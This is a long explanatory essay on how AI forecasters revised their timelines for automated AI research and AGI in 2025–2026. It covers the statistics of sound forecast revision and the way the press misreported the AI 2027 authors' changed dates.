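Greenblatt had underestimated how much it helps AI when work is easy to check. Companies can train AI on such tasks automatically, and the AI can also check its own work as it goes. It can write a set of tests, run its program, fix whatever fails and repeat this thousands of times, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. Using a system he built, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two large software projects. On a difficult AI research task, it made only a few days to just over a week of progress, mostly because it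 was poor at finding and choosing ideas.

Correcting a fivefold error about time horizons less than doubled his probability of full automation, because most AI research requires expensive experiments or good judgement about which ones to run. He thought AI's judgement was improving much more slowly than its other skills.

His headline probability of just under 30% by the end of 2028 was close to his estimate for AI research parity. He gave perhaps 26% for full automation, where firing everyone would slow progress by only about 5%. His older 15% estimate referred to full automation, so 26% is the fairer comparison.

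Greenblatt also warned against subtracting one median from another. His medians for AI research parity and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) are about three and a half years apart, but his median for the time between them is about 1.75 years if parity arrives before 2035. The difference arises because each stage has a small chance of taking very long, and these chances add up in the later date. Subtracting published medians will therefore usually overstate the length of takeoff.

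### Wiblin and Patel

In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, published in January 2026, Wiblin explained why many experts' timelines were lengthening. He argued, for example, that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them more time to think, and that companies could not repeat that gain without making many more chips.

By July, Wiblin was calling his earlier piece possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he withdrew much of the argument about thinking time, citing Redwood Research's finding that AI still cost about 3% as much as a person as it took on longer tasks. He also cited rapid revenue growth and useful coding agents, which had arrived about a year earlier than he had expected. But AI was still bad at messy work. An AI manager at a Stockholm café, for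 example, had spent most of the café's $18,000 in two months. Overall, Wiblin moved his expectations about a year earlier.

Patel changed his view more. He had argued for a year and a half that AI was much less useful because it couldn't learn on the job as people do. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

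In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still said it was wrong to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it could automate all office work, but he changed his estimate of how soon AI research would remove the weaknesses of such systems. AI has progressed quickly in mathematics, but mathematics is also easy to check, so Greenblatt's distinction gives a reason not to assume that research judgement will improve as quickly.

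In November, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many people revising their forecasts were only correcting a failure to update months earlier. This is a fair criticism of anyone who had ignored the companies' own accounts of faster progress. But the companies have an interest in appearing to move fast, so it was also reasonable to give more weight to an outside assessment.

### Christiano's three probabilities

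Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026 he gave three public lectures and an interview in a personal capacity. He put the chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, if nobody slows development (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Headlines reported other numbers. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gave the board member's estimate of the chance that AI would actually take over. The figure in EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) covers three years and assumes that AI companies do not take steps to prevent a takeover.

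The one-in-three and 10% figures are compatible. If a takeover within the year requires such a superintelligence, and both figures apply under the same conditions, the chance of a takeover once it exists is about 30%. Only the one-in-three figure is an AI timeline, because the others also depend on how AI behaves and how people respond.

In March 2026 Christiano had written that AI was around the 90th percentile of his timelines from 2021, apparently meaning that it was advancing about as fast as in the fastest tenth of the futures he had considered. He added that timelines of one to four years were "consistent with existing trends". That is weaker than assigning them a probability, so it is hard to say how much his view changed between March and November.

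### Sooner automation or a likelier explosion?

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, updated strongly towards earlier automation of AI research. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until AI reaches superintelligence.

Suppose that after full automation, AI progress that used to take a year takes three months. Ten years' worth of progress then takes 30 months if the pace stays constant. If each year's worth takes 20% less time than the one before, the total is about 13 months. If each takes 20% more time, because ideas become harder to find, the total is six and a half years. Two forecasters who agree on the date of automation could therefore still disagree about how fast AI will progress afterward.

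Davidson divided the feedback loop into three steps:

| Step | Davidson's change of view |
|---|---|
| Better AI does more research work | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More research work adds to total research effort, even without more computing power | Slightly stronger |
| More total effort produces better AI | A bit stronger |

Davidson was cautious mainly because of the second step. Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the view that extra research work barely helps. But it is little evidence of whether a shortage of computing power would stop progress from becoming, for example, ten times as fast. Davidson thought an explosion still might or might not happen, and he was less confident of one than the AI Futures Project seemed to be.

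He also noted that people who doubt AI's contribution can't dismiss the evidence altogether. If AI did not do the extra research work, a given amount of research must have produced more progress than expected, which strengthens the third step. This would not follow if Anthropic had hired much faster or, as Karthik Tadepalli argues, given its researchers much more computing power.

### Forecasters who expect a longer wait

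Erdil, often the sceptic in these debates, seems to have moved further than anyone else in the first table. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, his median for when AI could do 99% of remote jobs was 40 years away, compared with 13 for Cotra and four for Kokotajlo. By November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, or 14 years away. Full automation sounds at least as demanding as the older milestone, so the change in milestone probably does not explain the earlier date.

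Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagreed about the next few years. Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought even 20% was high enough to require a serious plan. Erdil also made predictions that people can check soon. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

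Thomas Kwa's simpler model, with its median of late 2032 for 99% automation of AI research, falls between their views. It starts from f, the share of research tasks that AI can do. People do the rest, so if AI finishes its share almost instantly, L researchers achieve as much as L ÷ (1 − f) would without AI. Automating 99% of the work therefore multiplies the team's effective size by 100. Research output is then:

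(L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

Here C is computing power, and the exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and computing power matter.

Kwa assumed f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. Effective compute grows about 13-fold a year at first, fivefold from better software and 2.6-fold from more chips. If that growth continues and turns into automation at a moderate rate, f reaches 99% between early 2031 and spring 2032. The fastest and slowest rates Kwa allowed widen this range to autumn 2028 through spring 2035.

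The model makes several cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates all of the research and that its progress on some tasks cannot make up for slow work on others. METR still concluded that any reasonable model would predict a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Kwa had spent only about 15 hours on the work and put little weight on the exact year.

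METR's November estimate for Anthropic is hard to reconcile with this model. The estimate implies a 2.4-fold speedup in algorithmic progress. Even with α at 0.35, the highest value Kwa allowed, that speedup would require a twelvefold increase in the research team's effective size, so AI would already have to be doing more than 90% of the research. Either the February model gives labour too little weight or AI has contributed less than METR guessed. If the model gives labour too little weight, its date is probably too late.

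Unlike most of these forecasters, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They still called AI transformative and expected it to keep improving quickly. They took automated AI research seriously without assuming that it would lead to superintelligence, and they saw a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones.

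Greenblatt's 20-fold gap supports the last point. The larger claim is hard to compare with an AI timeline because it concerns AI's effects on society. A SAR could arrive in 2027 without refuting it if hospitals, courts and construction firms still took decades to change. But Narayanan has described evidence that would count against it. In *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, Cotra asked about AI companies letting their systems lead teams, make procurement decisions and move large sums of money. Narayanan answered that this would substantially change his views.

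### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

Anthropic made its prediction in March 2025, in recommendations to the White House's science office. Greenblatt examined it that November in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* and found that Anthropic had stated it more strongly in some texts than in others. In a blog post, the company said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In the recommendations, it said only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in an earlier essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

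The company's description of powerful AI includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and working on its own for days or weeks. Greenblatt turned this into three abilities, each of which AI would have to perform with little or no human help:

- AI research
- the remote part of research and development at any one company, in most scientific fields
- the great majority of office jobs that people can do remotely

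He proposed counting the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously had none of these abilities at the start of July 2027. The first ability is the easiest to judge, at least for people inside the companies.

Greenblatt gave the prediction a 6% chance of coming true and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. If powerful AI does not arrive in time, the result will favour his view over Anthropic's by a factor of only about two (94% against 50%). If it does, the result will favour Anthropic's view by a factor of about eight (50% against 6%). However, Anthropic's wording was vague, and the grading depends heavily on what probability it meant. If it meant only 25%, a miss would hardly count against it.

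Greenblatt worked out what should happen before 2027 so that the prediction could be checked sooner. He compressed the rest of the AI 2027 story to about 60% of its length, because events were running roughly four months behind the story and powerful AI would have to arrive six months earlier than in the story for the prediction to hold.

| Date | What should have happened if Anthropic is right |
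|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast with AI |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast |
| December 2026 | AI fully automates research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI fully automates AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

The 2026 checkpoints have not settled whether progress is on schedule, because estimates of how much faster the engineers are differ. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in April and about a twelvefold uplift in October, which would put the company ahead of schedule. Kokotajlo's August estimate of a twofold uplift would put it behind. The December checkpoint is less ambiguous, and in November the AI Futures Project still treated fully automated coding as a future development.

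Greenblatt also wrote down in advance how he would revise his forecast. If, by June 2026, AI was making research engineers at least three times as fast and usually completing tasks that take them several weeks, he would raise his estimate of the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15%. He would also move his median date for full automation of AI research to around mid-2029. He wanted Anthropic to publish similar checkpoints and to admit it if its prediction failed.

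### Can a company's goal be graded?

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called these internal goals and said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". Greenblatt found it unclear to what extent they were predictions rather than ambitions. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that it had met the first goal and was still aiming to meet the second by March 2028.

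A forecaster who gives events a 50% chance should be wrong about half of them, but a company's goal comes without a probability, so missing it could reflect bad judgement or just high ambition. The company also influences the result. If OpenAI misses its March 2028 goal, its researchers may have found the problem harder than expected, or its managers may have moved computing power to products or decided to slow down for safety. When Lifland changes his median, by contrast, readers learn what he now believes.

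Another weakness of the first goal is that OpenAI both set and judged it. "Research intern" could describe an AI that finishes small experiments under close supervision or one that works alone for a month. Outsiders can grade such a goal only if the company defines a test beforehand, for example by specifying the kinds of task, the success rate and the amount of human help.

Anthropic has written a more precise threshold into its safety policy, but no date. The company will count AI as having dramatically accelerated progress when AI capabilities improve, or the company expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In November 2026 it told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Because the policy gives a number to check, Cotra could disagree, concluding from METR's assessment that Anthropic had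 already crossed the threshold.

A company's goal can also go from earlier than forecasts to later than them without changing, because the forecasts change. When OpenAI announced its goal of an automated researcher by March 2028, that date was more than a year and a half before Kokotajlo's median for AGI. By November 2026, all of the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. If OpenAI's automated researcher is roughly equivalent to a SAR, its goal is now later than their forecast.

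## What should a sound revision look like?

A forecaster who uses evidence well should expect the probability they give a fixed event, such as AGI arriving by the end of 2027, to stay the same on average. A median date, by contrast, usually moves later as time passes without the event. Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's medians for AGI moved earlier for years, then later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. Long runs of revisions in one direction can mean that a forecaster reacts too slowly, but these two series are too short, and their definitions changed too often, to show that.

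### Why a good forecast has no predictable drift

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and knows that a test result will come out next month. They think there is a one-in-four chance of a strong result, which would raise their probability to 70%. A weak result must then lower it to 30%, because 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%. If they planned to stay at 40% after a weak result, their average forecast next month would be 47.5%, so they should already be giving that figure today.

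The proof takes two lines. Write A for the event and E for the strong result:

P(A) = P(A and E) + P(A and not E)

P(A) = P(E) × P(A | E) + P(not E) × P(A | not E)

P(A | E) is the probability the forecaster will give A after learning E. The second line therefore says that today's forecast, on the left, equals the average of the possible future forecasts, on the right, weighted by how likely each one is. The same argument works for any number of possible results. Statisticians call a series with this property a martingale.

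The rule applies to the average revision, not the most likely direction. In the example, the forecaster has a 75% chance of revising downwards next month. Pruss (2023) gives another case, due to the philosopher Alan Hájek, in which a cable technician will come between 8 am and 4 pm. If every time is equally likely, the probability of an afternoon visit starts at 50%. There is a 75% chance that nobody has come by 10 am, in which case that probability rises to 67%. In the other 25% of cases the technician has already come and the probability falls to zero, so the average is still 50%.

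The probability of AGI by the end of 2027 behaves similarly. Most months pass without AGI, so the probability usually falls a little, and occasionally some news raises it a lot. A long run of small reductions can therefore be sound.

A long, slow climb can also be sound. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* defends people whose probability of something rises slowly for years, against critics who think they should notice the trend and jump straight to the end of it. The no-drift rule limits how common such climbs can be. Among good forecasters who start at 10%, no more than about one in nine should ever reach 90%, because one-ninth of 90% is already 10%. But if the evidence arrives gradually, those few will climb gradually, and nobody could have known at the start who they would be.

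### How waiting moves a median

The made-up forecaster from the first section shows why a median behaves differently. The table gives the forecaster's probabilities at the start of each year if the milestone has not yet arrived:

| Forecast made at the start of | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later | Median | Chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 8% | 32% | End of 2028 | 50% |
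| 2027 | | 28% | 17% | 11% | 9% | 36% | Mid-2029 | 44% |
| 2028 | | | 23% | 15% | 12% | 49% | December 2030 | 23% |

After 2027, 65 of the original 100 percentage points remain, so the new median is the date by which half of them, 32.5 points, have accumulated. 2028 and 2029 together hold 25 points, and the other 7.5 come from the 8 points in 2030, which puts the median in early December 2030.

Over the same two years, the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 falls from 50% to 23%, which is consistent with the no-drift rule. At the start of 2026, there was a 35% chance that the milestone would arrive within two years, which would raise the figure to 100%, and a 65% chance that it would not, which would lower the figure to 23%. The average of these two figures, weighted by their probabilities, is 50%.

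The median doesn't balance in this way. If we count the milestone's actual date as the final median when it arrives, the forecaster has a 10% chance of ending up at mid-2026, a 25% chance of mid-2027 and a 65% chance of December 2030. The average of these dates is August 2029, almost eight months later than the starting median, so even a perfect forecaster with these beliefs should expect their median to move later. The mean date would balance, but it depends on whether "later" means 2035 or 2200, and it doesn't exist if the milestone might never arrive.

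Waiting explains little of the 2025 revisions. A year without the milestone moves the median in the made-up example six months later, whereas Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years in nine months. In 2026, the forecasters moved their medians earlier, although waiting alone would have moved them later, so they must have changed their minds by somewhat more than the dates suggest.

### Testing a series of revisions

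If nobody can predict a good forecaster's next revision, earlier revisions shouldn't help to predict it. Suppose some news justifies raising an oil-price forecast by $10, but the forecaster raises it by $4 this month and $3 in each of the next two. Anyone who saw the first change could have guessed the others. The economist William Nordhaus devised a test for this pattern and, in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), applied it to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of his 51 tests, revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones, because the forecasters were taking in news gradually.

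Another test is how much a forecaster's probability moves in total. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measured movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero once the answer is certain. For a forecaster who uses evidence well, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the question eventually resolves, total movement should therefore average p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast.

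Their example is the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50%, and the second toss takes it to 0% or 100%. Total movement is then 0.25² + 0.5² = 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to 0% and stays there, so total movement is 0.25² = 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

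The same calculation applies to someone who gives AGI by the end of 2027 a 40% chance, then 15%, then 50%. This sequence is illustrative. Kokotajlo gave about 40% in April 2025, and 50% is the midpoint of the range his group gave in November 2026, but the 15% is invented.

| Forecast | Change squared | Uncertainty, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | | 0.24 |
| 15% | 0.0625 | 0.1275 |
| 50% | 0.1225 | 0.25 |

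The forecaster has moved by 0.185 and is slightly less certain than at the start. They should expect to move by another 0.25 before the question resolves. That would bring the total to 0.435, which is 1.8 times the 0.24 they should have expected at the start.

This is weak evidence of overreaction. Movement can't be negative, so if it averages 0.24, it can exceed 4.8 at most 5% of the time. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove a tighter limit of about 2, and their simulations suggest the real limit is nearer 1.3. The forecaster in the table would have to repeat the same pair of swings about seven times to get there. A sound forecaster's uncertainty can also rise for a while, as the AI Futures Project thought its own might if progress looked slow.

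The test is much more powerful with many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than there should have been. People who moved too much on one question also tended to do so on others. Forecasters move too much when they overreact to news or forget what they knew before it. Nordhaus found a different fault, with forecasters taking in news too gradually.

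A list of dates is much harder to judge than a list of probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that if a forecaster publishes only their expected value for some quantity, any sequence of values could come from good reasoning. Swinging repeatedly between 0.01 and 0.99 is very strange if the answer must be 0 or 1, but not if it could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000. Their proof concerns averages, but medians raise the same difficulty. Moving a median from 2028 to 2030 is a drastic change for someone who was sure that AGI would arrive between 2027 and 2029, but a modest one for someone like Lifland, whose 80% range for an automated coder (AC) ran to 2070.

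### What accurate forecasters do

The best evidence on how good forecasters revise comes from a tournament that the US intelligence community's research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people who answered questions from a pool of 481, such as whether a head of state would leave office by a given date. People could change their answers whenever they liked. The researchers randomly split each person's questions in half, measured how the person revised on one half, and checked whether this predicted accuracy on the other.

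They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

| How the person revised | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small, frequent changes | 0.292 |
| Large, frequent changes | 0.374 |
| Small, infrequent changes | 0.394 |
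| Large, infrequent changes | 0.432 |

The average person made two forecasts per question and changed their probability by 20 percentage points at a time. "Superforecasters", the top 2% in each season, later made about five forecasts per question and changed their probability by 11 points at a time.

Forecasters need not make their revisions deliberately small. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with all the changes 30% smaller, the scores got up to 4% worse. Making the changes 20% to 30% larger improved the scores very slightly. People who made small changes did well mostly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction. People who made frequent changes started out no better than anyone else but finished ahead, apparently because they kept looking for new information.

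Training had a similar effect. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of instruction on using historical base rates, combining sources and responding to news. Trained forecasters' revisions were 12% smaller, which accounted for roughly 29% of their gain in accuracy, although nobody had told them to make small changes.

Forecasts of AGI differ from the tournament's questions in two ways. Half of those questions closed within 81 days, so people soon learned how well they were doing, and the news mostly came in small pieces. The researchers warn that their results may not hold where a single announcement can resolve much of the uncertainty, as in drug trials. METR's assessment of Anthropic was more like a drug trial, because conclusions from months of confidential data came out in one day. A large revision in November 2026 is therefore not a bad sign in itself.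 The AI Futures Project's three published updates that year fit the habit of revising often.

### The two authors' medians since 2018

The AI Futures Project has traced Kokotajlo's median back to 2018. The early figures refer to several different things:

| Date | Kokotajlo's median | What the figure is based on |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | A 30% chance of AI matching human intelligence by 2040 |
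| Early 2020 | About 2050 | A 40% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | The "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | His "AI timelines" in general |
| December 2022 | 2027 | The same |
| November 2023 | 2027 | AI able to do 99% of remote jobs |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) |

In 2026 his median moved earlier again.

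The largest changes in the table are the least reliable. Kokotajlo never stated a median in 2018 or early 2020. Lifland inferred both from the probabilities in the last column, marking each "maybe". Those probabilities rose only from 30% to 40%, while the inferred median moved by 20 years. The next 20-year change came when the forecast switched to a different event, the point of no return, after which people's decisions can no longer alter how things turn out. That could happen well before AI is better than experts at everything.

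A forecaster's view can also change while their median stays the same. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025. Two years without fully automated AI research should have moved it somewhat later, so either he became a little more bullish or he didn't adjust for the time that had passed.

Lifland's record has fewer changes of definition and gives more reasons:

| Date | Lifland's median | Reason |
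|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Similar to a published estimate by another researcher |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent around people with shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of his model, and high scores on RE-Bench |
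| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished models |

He then moved it four years later during 2025, to 2035, and earlier again in 2026.

Lifland moved his forecast earlier five times in a row, then later twice, which is the kind of pattern Nordhaus found. Waiting can't explain the first five moves, because it pushes dates later. Lifland's account gives some support to the idea that he was slow to revise. In 2021 he was discounting the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted people who already believed in short timelines. If he had thought he would probably drop that discount later, he should have reduced it straight away.

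But AI also surprised almost everyone in those years, and a good forecaster who keeps being surprised in the same direction will keep revising in that direction. One question isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Adding Kokotajlo's record doesn't help much, because both men were watching the same events and later worked together.

The no-drift rule applies to errors in a model as well as to news, so a forecaster who expects to find errors that make the dates too early should move the dates later in advance. Lifland did this by giving 2030 for a superhuman coder (SC) when his models gave 2027 and 2028. Corrections then moved one model to November 2029, close to his own forecast. He still added two years to his AGI median in July 2025, partly because of the corrections. That can be reasonable, since finding several errors quickly suggests that there are more to find, but his earlier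 forecast had already allowed for some of them.

A reader told the AI Futures Project that they trusted its forecasting less because it had moved from 2027 to 2031. The actual move was smaller, but the reader was right to ask for smaller predictions that people could check sooner, each with a named forecaster. If forecasters also gave a probability for the same milestone by the same date at every update, readers could run the tests described above. With medians alone, readers can see which way a forecaster moved and roughly how far, but not whether they moved by the right amount.

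### Did people react more to fast news than to slow news?

Karthik Tadepalli, who criticised the November 2026 forecasts, also criticised how people had arrived at them, calling their updates "suspiciously asymmetric". He noted that some people had posted about feeling physically ill after reading METR's assessment of Anthropic. But he thought people should also give weight to the survey of OpenAI's researchers and Google DeepMind's research-automation results, which both suggest a much smaller effect.

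Unequal reactions can be sound, because surprising news should move a forecast more than expected news. Suppose someone gives a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) a 30% chance of arriving in 2027. They think there is a 4% chance that METR will find a very large acceleration, which would raise their forecast to 60%. The no-drift rule then says that any other finding should lower it to 28.75%, a drop of just over one point. Someone who rounds these small reductions to zero, month after month, will end up with a probability that is far too high.

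So it matters how surprising the evidence of slow progress was. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts of AI's 80% time horizon with data from inside the companies. A common way of extending METR's results gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI had found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google had. AI 2027's curve gave a ratio of more than 110. Those gaps should not surprise AI 2027's forecasters, who had always said that benchmark tasks are much easier than real work, and who required a time horizon of years partly for that reason. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world time horizon had grown far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This slow growth is harder for them to dismiss, because their methods depend on growth rates.

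Over a longer period, the charge doesn't fit the forecasters this account has followed most closely. The AI 2027 team moved their dates later several times in 2025. So did Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and his reasons show that he was judging the news against his expectations. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that time horizons were doubling every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically. Progress had sped up by around 50%, but he still lengthened his timeline because he had thought it might speed up much more. In the fastest case he had considered, the 50% time horizon would already have reached eight hours.

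The charge remains unresolved for November 2026. Lifland and colleagues published their forecast on 10 November, eight days before OpenAI released its figures, so they could not have used those figures. If the figures were lower than the group expected, its next forecast should predict automation somewhat later than it otherwise would have. Davidson, who wrote on the day OpenAI published, gave two separate reasons for revising strongly towards earlier automation. AI was already speeding up research more than he had expected, and its contribution was growing faster. Both reasons depend on METR's account of one company, so contrary evidence from two others should count against them.

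### Were the revisions late?

Zvi Mowshowitz made nearly the opposite complaint to Tadepalli's, that many people should have revised their forecasts months earlier. He asked what they had expected to read in a report from inside Anthropic. Nine days earlier, he had called METR's finding "what has been obviously happening".

The no-drift rule supports this complaint. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described people who become much more worried about AI each time a better model comes out. That makes sense if the model is better than they expected, but if they had expected it all along, they should have been worried already. Similarly, someone may have thought METR was 80% likely to find a doubling, and that a SAR in 2027 had a 60% chance if METR found one and a 20% chance if it didn't. That person should have put the overall chance at 52% before the report. If they put it at 30%, their forecast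 was already too low, and METR's report only made them notice.

This does not describe the AI Futures Project. Its forecasters were surprised, since their August model had given so much acceleration less than a 4% chance, and they revised within five days. If they made a mistake, it was in August, when they gave too little weight to the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff had reported. They had reason to doubt that report, because the programmers in METR's first trial had misjudged their own speed, but they could still have given it more than a 4% chance of being roughly right.

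## Should authors announce a changed forecast, and how prominently?

AI 2027 disclosed nearly all the changes in its forecasts, but during 2025 it mostly did so in comments and short posts that few readers of the scenario would have seen. Many people first learned that the dates had moved from news reports, which exaggerated the delay. Forecasters should announce a change in either direction where people saw the original date, and should compare old and new figures for the same forecaster and milestone. Renaming the scenario is harder to justify, because the forecasts returned to 2027 within a year.

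### Changes mentioned in passing

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks. To keep up with what the authors believed, they would have had to look elsewhere:

| Change | How the authors disclosed it |
|---|---|
| February 2025: Kokotajlo's AGI median moves from 2027 to 2028 | An online remark that began "My AGI timelines median is now in 2028 btw" |
| May 2025: both models for a superhuman coder (SC) give dates 15 to 18 months later | No announcement, then an apology in June |
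| August 2025: Kokotajlo's AGI median moves to the end of 2029 | A short post about a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025: Kokotajlo's AGI median moves to about 2030 | A post on the social network X that began "Yep!" |
| December 2025: the new model gives later dates | A long blog post and an interactive website |
| April, August and November 2026: the dates move earlier | A blog post each time |

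Eli Lifland changed the forecast in May 2025 without telling readers, so anyone who had quoted the old medians would have learned of the change only by returning to the page. titotal, the physicist who criticised the models in June, had seen the new version. Lifland apologised for "quietly updating" the forecast and promised an announcement. He explained that Kokotajlo had not yet reviewed the new model in depth or factored it into his own views. That is a good reason to delay announcing what the authors now believe, but Lifland could have told readers in one dated sentence that the published numbers had changed.

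Lifland handled a smaller correction better. In the same reply, he predicted that titotal's criticisms would not move the group's overall median significantly. When he later thought they might, he left his original prediction in place and added a note after it, so readers could see both views.

Other disclosures were frank but hard to find. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a long blog post, argued against a date that none of the *AI 2027* authors held as a median, and the blogger imagined gloating at Christmas 2027 once the scenario had failed. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the blogger mostly seemed to be arguing that timelines are longer than 2027, and that the authors "actually all agree on that".

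### "Officially postponed"

In his November 2025 post, Kokotajlo agreed that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. He added that the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still". He was telling people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". This was a small change from August, when he had given the end of 2029.

To people who knew AI 2027 mainly by its title, the changed forecast looked like a retreat. Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry and felt misled by the scenario. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had called AI 2027 a work of fiction when it came out. He now told readers that they could worry less, and that American policy and much of the economy were based on a myth.

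Marcus claimed more than Kokotajlo's post supported. He wrote that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. The philosopher Toby Ord later found that one of Kokotajlo's distributions, with a median of about 2031, still gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during that term. Marcus also wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. Kokotajlo's median was sometime in 2030, so whether he agreed depends on whether that year counts as part of the decade.

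Krishnan's anger is better evidence of a communication problem. Scott Alexander had told readers of Astral Codex Ten at the launch that Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. Krishnan, an official working on AI policy, still felt misled seven months later, so the disclosure had not reached some of the people who most needed it.

On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added their note to the AI 2027 front page, in brackets in the introduction, above the story but several paragraphs below the opening. It begins "we don't know exactly when AGI will be built", and in it they explain that 2027 was their modal year. They describe their medians as "somewhat longer", and those words link to a tutorial on skewed histograms.

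The note also links to the authors' latest forecasts, but they did not keep this link up to date. It still led to a forecast from January 2026 after they had added a link to their 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, at the top of the page. By then they had moved their dates earlier at least once, so a visitor who followed the link would have found a later date than the authors then expected.

### How the delay grew in the headlines

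The AI Futures Project published its new model on 31 December 2025, and several newspapers soon reported on it. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* carried the Guardian's story. It reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and gave 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. The article mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines, but still compared the new dates with 2027.

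In its January 2026 correction, the AI Futures Project listed each outlet's errors:

| Error | Outlets |
|---|---|
| Implying that the authors had been confident of 2027 | Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old modal year with the new model's output on median parameters | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old modal year with Kokotajlo's new medians | Washington Post |
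| Presenting the website's default forecast, which used Lifland's parameters, as Kokotajlo's view | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

When AI 2027 came out, its modal year was 2027, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. A journalist who compared the modal year with either median could have reported a delay of one or four years, even though neither forecaster had changed his forecast.

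Mixing up the two forecasters made the apparent delay larger. The table below shows the effect for AGI, treating a forecast that names only a year as the middle of that year:

| Comparison | Old date | New date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's old and new medians | Mid-2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
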